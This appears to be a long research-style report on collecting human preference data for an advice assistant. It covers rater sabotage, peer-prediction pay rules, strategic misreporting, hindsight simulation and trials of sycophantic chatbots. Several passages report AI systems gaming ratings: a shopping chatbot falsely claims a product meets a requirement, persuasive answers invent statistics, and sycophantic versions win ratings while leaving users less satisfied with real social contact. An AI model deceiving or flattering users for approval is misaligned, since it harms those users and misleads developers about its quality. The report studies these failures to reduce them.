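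When raters use AI, the advice team pays human wages for a model's judgement. If ten raters consult the same assistant, their ratings will also look like independent agreement. Keystroke records would help show whether written reasons were pasted in, but switching between tabs is weak evidence of AI use because careful raters also do it to check facts. A supervisor could instead ask a rater to talk through two or three recent comparisons, since someone who read them can usually say what decided her choice.

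### Raters who choose the worse answer on purpose

Cox also interviewed a contractor who felt guilty about having worked on models for several companies, and who either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the contractor at greater length. The contractor doubts that this makes much difference among hundreds of raters, but adds that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

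The doubt is mostly justified when one rater acts alone. Suppose that careful raters choose B 80% of the time, and that one of 50 equally productive raters reverses every choice. B's share falls to 78.8% and its learned lead falls from 1.39 to 1.31. A rater who guessed instead would do about half as much damage. The danger grows if many raters reverse their choices, or if one targets a kind of request that few others judge.

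Gold questions make consistent sabotage easy to detect. A guesser has only a 0.6% chance of getting four or fewer of 20 right, so a score that low almost certainly means the rater can tell which answers are better and is choosing the others. She may be doing this by mistake because she misunderstood which button means what, so a supervisor should ask before accusing her. A saboteur who reverses only half her choices is harder to identify, because she scores like someone who guesses.

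### When the gold answer is wrong

A more basic problem with gold questions arises when the team chooses them because a reward model predicts the answers with high confidence. These questions test whether a rater is paying attention, but a bonus tied to them can also pay her to repeat the model's biases.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model gives one answer a 99.99% chance of being preferred only when that answer scores about 9.2 points higher than the other. In the running example, B's lead with careful raters was 1.39 points. Questions like whether to quit a job would therefore rarely become gold questions, unless the model had learned to overrate some feature of one answer, such as a confident tone. The model could have such a bias and still closely match recorded human preferences, because people can share the bias.

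Suppose the answer key for four of the 20 gold questions favors a confident answer that leaves out an important fact. A rater who is swayed by confidence has a 90% chance of matching the key on each question, and passes 95.7% of the time. A more perceptive rater does equally well on the other 16 questions, but on each of the faulty four she has a 90% chance of noticing the missing fact and being marked wrong. She passes only 31% of the time. With a 20-dollar bonus for passing, she earns almost 13 dollars less on average than the first rater, and a firm that dismisses raters who fail would probably lose her.

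We don't know how often reward models are confidently wrong about advice, but there is evidence that their errors can favor one kind of answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, existing reward models matched users' clear preferences only 58.8% of the time on average. They and a general AI judge also chose the answer that used personal information substantially more often than the users did. Those results cover all the clear preferences, not just the pairs on which the models were most certain, so the error rate among gold questions selected by certainty could be much lower. But if the remaining errors also favor answers that use personal information, the bonus will reward raters for making the same errors.

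The team can avoid most of this by writing its own gold questions. Ten of the 20 could come from the pilot pairs with omissions or hidden errors, where experts have already agreed on the better answer, and the other ten could have obvious answers. The team should score the two sets separately. A rater who fails the obvious questions isn't paying attention. One who passes those but misses the faults in the harder ones is attentive, and taking away her bonus won't teach her what to look for, so she needs training or a different kind of request to rate.

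Raters who never saw the pilot should judge the questions first. If most raters with good records on other work reject a gold answer, an expert should re-examine it before anyone loses money over it. Experts can't settle every question, though, because many of the 1,000 judgements on quarrels, risky plans and reassurance depend on what the user values. Any bonus for those would have to be based on how raters' answers compare with one another.

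## Paying for honest judgement where no right answer is known

Many of the team's 1,000 judgements on quarrels, risky plans and reassurance have no known right answer. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons of answers usually lack a "true label", because raters may legitimately prefer different things. If the team scored raters against an answer key, it would therefore mark some careful raters wrong.

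Whether the user ends up better off is closer to a fact, but nobody knows it when the team pays its raters. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) gives several reasons why an outcome may be useless for setting pay. It may stay private, as when only the user knows whether he regrets resigning. It may depend on the ratings themselves, as when one committee member can veto an applicant. Or it may come "too far in the future" to motivate anyone. The researchers proposed paying each rater according to what another rater reports about the same thing. They called this peer prediction, a term that now covers a family of payment rules.

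### Scoring what a report predicts

Paying raters for agreeing with each other can reward dishonesty. Miller and colleagues show this with an example about products, which applies equally well to advice. Suppose half of all answers are sound, and careful raters approve 85% of the sound ones and 45% of the unsound ones. Approval is so common that when one rater disapproves of an answer, the next still has a 54% chance of approving it. If the first rater is paid for matching the next, she is more likely to be paid if she falsely reports that she approves.

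Miller and colleagues instead turn the rater's report into a forecast. If she reports approval, the forecast is a 71% chance that the next rater will approve; if she reports disapproval, it is 54%. Her score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to the next rater's actual report. A rater who disapproves loses an average of 0.69 points by reporting honestly and 0.75 by reporting falsely. At a dollar a point, honesty leaves her six cents better off on average. The firm can add a constant to turn these losses into payments, and multiply the scores to widen that gap.

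This makes honesty a "truthful equilibrium", meaning that each rater does best by being honest if she expects the others to be honest. But it doesn't guarantee that raters will be honest, or that their honest opinions are right. If everybody approves everything without reading it, that is also an equilibrium, and it pays better because raters lose only 0.34 points per report, compared with an average of 0.63 when everybody is honest.

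The rule also requires the firm and the raters to know the same starting figures, which here are the share of sound answers and the two approval rates. The advice team doesn't have these figures. Among answers of the same quality, raters' impressions must be independent of one another, which isn't true of raters who share a weakness for confident prose.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT published a rule in *Science* that doesn't require the firm to know those figures. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will choose each option. According to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a page from Prelec's laboratory, the predictions reveal what people know about what other people know. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

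$$\text{answer score} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{share who chose it}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

Suppose 40% of raters choose B, but the average prediction for B, calculated as a geometric mean, was 25%. Each rater who chose B scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. If the average prediction for A was 75%, the 60% who chose A each score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, although they are the majority. Raters also receive a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

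Raters can expect to earn more by answering honestly because holding an opinion is some evidence that others hold it. Raters who prefer B therefore predict more support for B than raters who prefer A do. Each rater expects the group as a whole to underestimate how many people share her view, so her true answer is the one most likely to be surprisingly common.

Since the serum doesn't depend on a correct answer, it suits questions of taste better than the other rules here. But its guarantee assumes that everyone starts from the same background beliefs and requires a very large group, and the team has only ten people judging each pair. Other researchers have adapted the serum to small groups, but in one version everyone can earn the maximum by giving the same answer every time.

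Researchers have tested this rule on people, which is not true of most of the others. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes studies in which participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items were invented. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. However, these participants only had to report what they already knew, whereas a rater has to read two pieces of advice before she has an opinion about them. The serum may therefore stop her from lying without giving her a reason to read closely.

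The predictions can be useful even if the team doesn't pay for them. MIT News reports that choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. In the 40–60 split above, this method picks B. It could help when most raters overlook the missing insurance warning and those who notice it expect the others to miss it. But all the questions tested had right answers, so for advice the method is worth trying only on pairs that differ in a fact.

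### Agreement beyond habit

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh wanted a rule for raters who have to be persuaded to make an effort. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013), the firm pays for agreement on a shared item but subtracts the agreement it would expect from the raters' habits. In the simplest version, it takes one comparison that both raters judged and one further comparison from each that the other did not judge. A rater gains a point if the two made the same choice on the shared comparison, and loses a point if their choices on the separate comparisons happen to match. On average,

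$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree on a shared item}) - P(\text{agree across different items})$$

Suppose the first answer is better in half of the comparisons, and two careful raters are each right 80% of the time. On a shared item, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. Across different items, they match 50% of the time by chance. Each earns the difference, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Two raters who always click the first answer agree on everything, shared or not, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0, and two who flip coins earn 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

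Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under this rule, and that no rater earns more in any other equilibrium. If there is even a small chance that someone trustworthy judges each item, careful work becomes essentially the only equilibrium, and the firm doesn't need to know who that person is. The proof assumes that each comparison has a better answer, even though nobody can check it, so it doesn't cover differences in values. It also assumes that a rater who makes no effort is right half the time, that raters' mistakes are independent, and that raters don't know whom the firm will compare them with.

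The incentive is expensive because careful judgement earns an average of only 0.18 points. If a rater needs 60 cents more to judge carefully than to click at random, each point must be worth at least 3.33 dollars. Scores can be negative, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every payment. At that minimum, the team would pay an average of 3.93 dollars per scored comparison, and it would need a second rater for each.

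Ordinary raters also may not find this equilibrium, since few will work out the mathematics. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents (2022)* proves that participants who learn by trial and error can converge on honest reporting under this type of rule, if they use certain learning methods and choose between two options. The proof applies to idealised learners, so it's unclear whether contractors on a six-week project would behave this way.

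### How a cheap cue beats careful thought

Suppose two raters always pick the longer answer, which appears first half the time. They agree on every shared comparison, and their picks on different comparisons match half the time. Without needing to read the answers, each earns 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, almost three times what the careful raters earn.

The subtraction catches raters who always click "first", because that habit shows up on every item. It doesn't catch raters who always choose the longer answer, because the longer answer, like the better one, changes position from one comparison to the next. The table gives a rater's average score, assuming that the longer answer is the better one half the time.

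| What she does | Other raters judge carefully | Other raters pick the longer answer | Other raters pick the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the longer answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Picks the first answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rater earns most by judging the way her colleagues do, whether they work carefully or go by length. If a share $s$ of the others go by length, careful work earns 0.18(1 − $s$) and going by length earns 0.50$s$. Going by length pays better once $s$ passes 26%, even before counting the effort it saves. Raters don't have to conspire to reach that share, since many may start with a mild preference for longer answers. A warm tone or a row of headings would work equally well as a shared cue.

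The rule can also penalize the rater the team most wants to keep. Suppose the other raters like encouragement so much that they pick the worse answer 80% of the time. A rater who is right 80% of the time then agrees with them on only 32% of shared comparisons and scores −0.18, while the other raters score 0.18 when paired with one another.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that this weakness is general. They studied students who grade each other's essays. A student can put in the effort to read an essay properly, or just glance at its length, formatting and grammatical mistakes. A rule that rewards students based only on their reports, without assuming in advance how those reports should be distributed, can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about superficial features. Gao and colleagues proved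 that for every such rule there are situations in which all the students would be better off ignoring quality. They describe the experimental evidence as mixed. In three studies they cite, people reported truthfully under rules of this kind, but in a fourth they colluded on uninformative answers.

### Newer rules for comparisons

Later designs fit the format of preference data better, but the same problem remains. *Carrot and Stick (2024)* describes a payment rule for comparisons that uses three answers, A, B and C. If a rater prefers A to B, that suggests A is strong and B is weak, so C should beat B more often than it beats A. One colleague compares C with B, and another compares C with A. The rater who chose A earns a bonus if the first colleague prefers C to B, and pays a penalty if the second prefers C to A.

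The rule assumes that preferences are roughly transitive, so that an answer that beats a strong rival tends to beat a weak one too. Length is perfectly transitive, so raters can earn more by judging on length than by judging carefully. If all three raters go by length and the three lengths fall in random order, a rater earns 1/3 of a point on average, compared with 0.12 if all three are careful and 80% accurate. The researchers tested the rule on existing data about sushi preferences and music listening, so they did not observe how people behave when the rule sets their pay.

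Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay raters for agreement between whole rankings, aiming to reward honesty even when raters have to reduce detailed impressions to an order. They score each ranking against that of another rater chosen at random, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four answers make six pairs, so two raters who agree on five of them score (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In tests on synthetic data and a dataset of sushi preferences, the payments responded more strongly to report quality than payments under competing rules did. However, the rule would also give the maximum score of 1 to two raters who both ranked answers by length.

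In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) study effort and honesty together. In their model, a rater decides both how hard to work and whether to report what she finds, and her choices follow the same assumptions that developers make when they train reward models. The researchers set out three properties a good payment rule should have. Judging by the names, one rules out equilibria among uninformed raters, one makes honesty close to the best response when other raters are honest, and one makes effort worthwhile. They propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but they only "hope to prove" that it has all three properties and report no experiment with raters, so the team can't use it yet.

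### Spot checks instead of peer scores

Gao and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy. With some probability, a trusted evaluator judges the same item, and the rater's pay depends on whether the two agree. Otherwise, she gets a fixed payment. Her pay no longer depends on what other raters do, so she gains nothing by copying their habits.

Take a contractor who is right 80% of the time and an expert who is right 90% of the time, and score them by the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. They agree on 74% of shared comparisons, so careful work earns 0.24 points per check. Going by length earns nothing. If careful work costs the contractor 60 cents more per comparison and each point is worth 20 dollars, the share of comparisons the team has to check is at least

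$$\frac{0.60}{20 \times 0.24} = 12.5\%$$

The team does better to ignore the other raters on the unchecked comparisons. If it paid peer scores there too, at the same 20 dollars a point, raters who all go by length would earn 10 dollars on each unchecked comparison, and careful raters would earn 3.60. The team would then have to check 62.5% of the work before careful raters as a group came out ahead. Gao and colleagues proved that all the peer-prediction rules they examined have this drawback, which is why they wrote in their paper's subtitle that peer prediction "makes things worse".

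Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale of crowdsourcing, and the cost is a real objection. Checking 12.5% of the contractors' 8,000 comparisons would take 1,000 expert judgements and cost 52,500 dollars at half an hour each. Paying 80 dollars a point would let the team check only 250 comparisons, for about 13,000 dollars. But each of the 50 contractors would then face only five checks on average, with 80 dollars riding on every match, so luck would decide much of their bonus. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that rewards cost the organiser nothing and that participants don't mind risk. The first assumption suits course marks better than wages. They report that such a system worked well over three years in a large class, which is encouraging, but the participants were students rather than paid raters.

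When the benefit of advice shows only later, the trusted evaluator can't know the outcome either. A practical spot check gives an expert plenty of time, access to sources and, if the user agrees, details of his savings and family, all of which the contractor lacked. She judges the pair of answers without seeing the contractor's choice. She can establish that answer A assumed an income the user doesn't have, but not that his business will fail. The method works only if contractors match the expert's verdict more closely by reading carefully than by relying on a superficial cue. If experts also favor encouraging answers, the checks will pay contractors to prefer them.

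The team could instead wait and compare the contractor's choice with what happened to the user. This would delay her bonus by months, and chance strongly affects what happens to any one user. If the outcome favours the better answer only 60% of the time, a careful contractor scores 0.06 per check, and the team would have to follow up half of all comparisons instead of an eighth. Outcomes are therefore too noisy to set individual bonuses, although many outcomes taken together may be informative.

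When a disagreement comes only from differing values, an expert's verdict is no more correct than a rater's. The team should pay a flat hourly rate for those judgements, with no bonus for agreement. It can still check that raters did the reading by asking for a written reason and seeing whether it mentions the relevant facts from the request.

### Raters who misreport to steer the assistant

Peer scores and spot checks are meant to prevent shirking, but a rater who wants to change how the assistant behaves may work very hard. Liu and colleagues model raters who answer at random to save effort, and contrast them with raters who misreport to pull the result towards their own interests. Suppose a rater thinks people should stay in secure jobs. She sees that answer A is better for a user who has two years of savings, but picks B to make the assistant more cautious. She reads closely, passes the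 gold questions and makes the same choice when she sees a pair again.

Nobody knows how often paid raters deliberately misreport their judgements. Researchers mostly argue by analogy, for instance to people who rate something 0 or 10 to move an average, or to weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain. In the data, a misreport also looks the same as a sincere opinion, such as the belief that nobody should resign.

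In theory, one such rater can do a lot of damage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models raters who each have their own reward function and report comparisons so that the trained assistant will suit them. In its simplest example, one rater cares only about one quality, say freedom, and the other only about a second, say security. A balanced answer has 0.5 of each quality, and a one-sided answer has 0.75 of freedom and no security. If both raters are honest, the balanced answer wins with a total benefit of 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike security as much as she likes freedom, the balanced answer's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the one-sided answer wins. Her benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to zero.

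A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that in the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ raters achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, however much data it has. The proof relies on a classic result that a voting system nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

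Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the assistant can adjust each quality independently of the others. Their method estimates a separate reward function for each rater, takes the median weight on each quality, and trains the assistant against a pessimistic estimate of that median. A median is less sensitive to exaggeration than a mean. If five raters give security weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the last rater claims 9 instead, the mean rises from 0.46 to 2.08 but the median stays at 0.5.

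The method is only approximately strategyproof, because it estimates each rater's reward function. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater roughly halves the most that anyone can gain by misreporting, so the method needs a lot of data from every rater. One part of the error also grows with the number of raters. A team that doubles its raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part constant. The advice team has about 160 comparisons per contractor. The method also requires reward functions to be weighted sums of known qualities. The work is entirely theoretical, with no trial on people.

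*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) adjusts each rater's weight over time. In its model, raters report how likely it is that one answer is better, and they want as much influence as possible. After each round, the developer learns which answers its customers preferred and reduces each rater's weight in proportion to her squared error. If a rater believes answer B has a 70% chance of being preferred, honestly reporting 70% gives her an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Reporting 100% raises it to 0.30, so she should expect to lose more influence if she exaggerates.

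Hao and Duan proved that honesty is each rater's best strategy under this rule. They also proved that the developer's average loss, compared with following the most accurate rater from the start, shrinks towards zero over more rounds, though this takes time. With five raters and the step size they recommend, the honest rater has three times the exaggerator's weight after 100 rounds, but only about 1.3 times in the last of six weekly rounds. The simulations used randomly generated preferences on a summarising task, with no human raters.

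The rule also requires the developer to learn customers' real preferences after every round, but that information is missing for lasting benefit. If the team used thumbs-up clicks instead, raters would gain influence by predicting which answers please people immediately. The proof also assumes that raters want weight for its own sake. A rater with a cause might gain influence by rating resignation letters honestly, then use it to promote that cause on questions about resigning.

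Hao and Duan found that medians fail in their setting, which seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, but the raters in the two settings want different things. A rater who wants the assistant to match her views can't do better than an honest report by exaggerating past the median. If she instead wants the developer to adopt her own report, she will try to guess where the median will fall, and the reports drift to a common point that may match nobody's opinion.

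Another option is to charge raters for their influence. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation (2024)* describes a rule under which each rater pays for the harm her report does to the others, which makes honesty her best strategy whatever they do. Under this rule, the rater who cares only about freedom would pay 0.5 for a lie that gains her 0.25. According to the paper, most existing programmes don't enforce such a rule. The rule would also be hard to defend to contractors, because an honest rater with an unusual opinion would pay whenever her opinion changed the result.

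The advice team has a simpler way to limit steering. It can divide the 1,000 judgements on quarrels, risky plans and reassurance equally among 50 people, so that each supplies 2% of them, and assign them at random so that nobody can choose the topics she cares about. The team can also retrain the reward model several times, leaving out a different rater each time, to see whose absence changes its scores most. Someone should read that rater's reasons before the team discards her ratings, since they may differ because she is the only one in the group who has run a business.

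## Asking again after the consequences are known

Even careful, honest raters judge advice before anyone has acted on it, but there are four ways to bring later information in.

| Method | What the team learns | Wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask users later | How they see the advice after acting on it | Weeks or months | Most people don't reply |
| Show raters a simulated outcome | How the advice looks if a model's forecast comes true | None | The forecast may be wrong |
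| Run a randomised trial | How groups of users with different assistants fare | Weeks or months | It compares whole versions, not single answers |
| Predict the late outcome from early signs | How users will probably fare | Days | The link between sign and outcome may not hold |

### Deciding what "better off" means

All these methods need a definition of benefit. Anderson and colleagues define well-being as how much an interaction supports a person's functioning and life over the longer run, rather than their mood at the time. They suggest measuring outcomes such as less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Denton and colleagues divide well-being into four facets: thinking skills, relationships, emotional state, and identity and agency, which covers self-worth and a sense of purpose.

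The facets can move in opposite directions for the same person. Six months after opening his business, the user may be more anxious than he was in his old job and see less of his friends, yet feel for the first time that his work matters. The advice would look like a failure on a questionnaire about mood and a success on one about purpose. The team should ask about both and decide which answer counts most before it sees any replies.

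It should also ask for facts that need little interpretation, such as whether he resigned, whether he has health insurance and how many months his savings will last. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) measured only how good people thought the advice was, and recommends that future trials record whether people complete small first steps and keep going.

### Rating a simulated outcome

A hindsight rating is a judgement a rater gives after seeing a real or simulated outcome of the answer. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on such ratings and compared them with chatbots trained on immediate ratings.

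In their main setting, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products of one kind, such as televisions. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features. The customer can't see the features, and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. Two other settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, work the same way, with features such as fresh pasta or mentoring. After the conversation, the customer picks one of the three options or none, and the researchers score the result:

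$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the purchase fails the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable option}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one example, two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860. A third costs $1,010, and its listing doesn't give the resolution. Buying the cheaper 8K set scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended the $1,438 set.

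The ratings used in training came from a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The model played the customer, simulated the outcome of the purchase and judged the service. For each setting it compared 11,000 pairs of conversations, 10,000 of them for training. Under immediate feedback, it chose the more satisfying conversation before receiving any information about the outcome. Under "partial hindsight", it first received some of that information, such as whether the television met the requirement. The table shows shopping results for a seven-billion-parameter chatbot trained with either a reward model or DPO.

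| Training method | Ratings | Final satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero, the score for a customer who leaves without buying. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility both rose, although satisfaction ended lower than with immediate ratings. This may be partly because an honest chatbot sometimes has to say that no product fits. The same pattern appeared in the restaurant and course settings with a different chatbot.

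Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained shopping chatbots on 200 people recruited online. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used the one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants asked about features and prices, received answers the chatbots had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

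| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served customers better. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings also had no significant correlation with how well those people had done.

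### Why a simulated outcome weakens the motive to mislead

A rater who scores advice immediately has to predict what will happen if the user follows it, and the answer she is reading can change her prediction. Suppose the user's business has a 30% chance of surviving, and count survival as +1, failure as −1 and staying in his job as 0. Resigning is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If answer A persuades the rater that the chance is 80%, she values resigning at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Training on her ratings rewards whatever raised her estimate, including the invented statistic.

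With hindsight simulation, a model samples the outcome without answer A in its input. If it gives businesses like this one a 40% chance, resigning scores −0.2 on average, however confident A sounds. An answer that keeps him in his job scores higher, at 0. The simulator's estimate was ten percentage points too high, but A couldn't have raised it. Liang and colleagues' central argument is that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant writes, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to cause them.

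Even without a motive to mislead, the assistant can still give bad advice. If the simulator estimates that the business has a 60% chance of succeeding, resigning appears to be worth 0.2, and the assistant learns to recommend it even though its true value is −0.4. All the ratings would then share the simulator's bias instead of the raters' bias.

The argument also requires the developer to keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. That is easy in a shop, where a product list shows whether the television has 8K resolution. It is harder for personal advice, because most of what is known about the user comes from the conversation. If the simulator receives A's statistic along with information about the user's savings, A can influence the forecast again.

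Seeing a simulated outcome also can't help a rater correct an error that the outcome doesn't reveal. Liang and colleagues show a case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on partial hindsight described the $950 one as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it and got the racks, so the outcome didn't reveal that a cheaper option existed. Similarly, a user whose business survives after he quits his job may never learn that he could have tested it on weekends.

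The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if a simulation covers $N$ steps into the future, the difference in value it reports between two assistants is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible benefits in one step, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Suppose a step is a month, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and monthly benefits run from 0 to 1, so that the most anyone can gain in total is 10. After one year, the error can still be as large as 2.5, a quarter of the total. After three years, it is at most 0.2. The bound assumes that the simulation is accurate as far as it goes, which is harder to achieve for a business in its third year than for a television.

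### Simulated raters and simple outcomes

Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. It chose the same chatbot as the majority in all ten, and its buying decisions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 70% of the time would still have about a 3% chance of matching it in all ten. The scenarios were also shopping decisions with one absolute requirement, which leaves people little to disagree about.

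They also tried a much weaker simulator, the seven-billion-parameter model they were training. Utility reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings. So the method doesn't need an excellent forecaster, at least when the outcome is whether a product has a listed feature. The test is weaker evidence for hard questions on which the simulator shares the assistant's errors. For example, a language model trained on a thousand interviews with successful founders and few with failed ones may overrate new businesses both as an adviser and as a simulator.

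The people in the human study risked none of their own money, and they learned the outcome of their purchase within minutes but didn't have to live with it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations, and that people with different tolerances for risk may value the same outcome differently.

The advice team can use the method where consequences follow from rules. For the 2,500 comparisons that depend on checkable facts, it could show the rater that the user resigned, lost his employer's health insurance and had to pay for his own. Records of real businesses are a better guide than a model's predictions to whether his business would survive. The team should show the rater several outcomes in realistic proportions, because a rater who sees only a bankruptcy may blame sound advice for bad luck. It also needs to follow some real users and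 compare what happens to them with the simulator's forecasts.

### Trials that followed people for weeks

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one of the largest trials of this kind (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). They randomly assigned 2,302 people, representative of the UK population, to nine groups. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and the ninth discussed hobbies with it. Across the eight advice groups, the researchers varied whether the model had safety instructions, recommended specific actions, and knew personal details about the participant. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

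By then, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The figure was 77.7% when the model had access to personal details and 73.6% when it didn't. People followed career advice least often, at 65%. More than 60% reported taking the recommended action even when an AI grader classed it as high-stakes.

The advice slightly lowered well-being immediately after the conversation and made no lasting difference compared with the chat about hobbies. Among people who received advice, those given the personalised version later reported higher well-being than the others. How often people follow advice is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps them.

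The null result is easy to overstate. Both groups in the comparison talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. If the nine groups were equal in size, the hobby group had only about 256 people, and a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.19 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people). A single 20-minute conversation could easily help by less than that. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, although these made up only 0.09% of the model's messages.

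Longer use raises the question of dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

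After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, people assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topics, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People who used either voice ended somewhat less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, though these advantages shrank with heavy use. The effects were tiny. For personal topics, the regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness and −0.06 for dependence.

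People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This result sounds the most alarming but is the least certain, because Fang and colleagues didn't assign the amount of use. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether average changes over the four weeks came from the chatbot or from the season.

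*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that comes closer to the team's problem because it varied how far the assistant agreed with people. The 1,364 participants, all in the United States, either had no assigned AI or discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, criticism alone might explain the difference. The neutral version in this trial avoids that problem because it presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

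| Measure | Sycophantic version compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Felt understood by the AI, conversation by conversation | Higher |
| Found the conversation helpful and felt better after it | Higher |
| Satisfaction with real social contact over the three weeks | Lower: 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Felt understood by other people | No significant difference |
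| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

A developer who read only the ratings after each conversation would release the sycophantic version. People who used that version were later less satisfied with their social contact, but the difference was small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic group would be more satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Satisfaction with social contact was also an exploratory measure, though the researchers had registered it in advance. They found no difference between the versions in people's general emotional well-being.

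Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the participant was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so ordinary conversations would probably show smaller effects. But the assistant forgot each conversation and the study lasted only three weeks, so longer use of an assistant with memory might show larger ones. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The team could easily improve its own questions by asking separately whether an answer was useful and whether it made the person feel understood.

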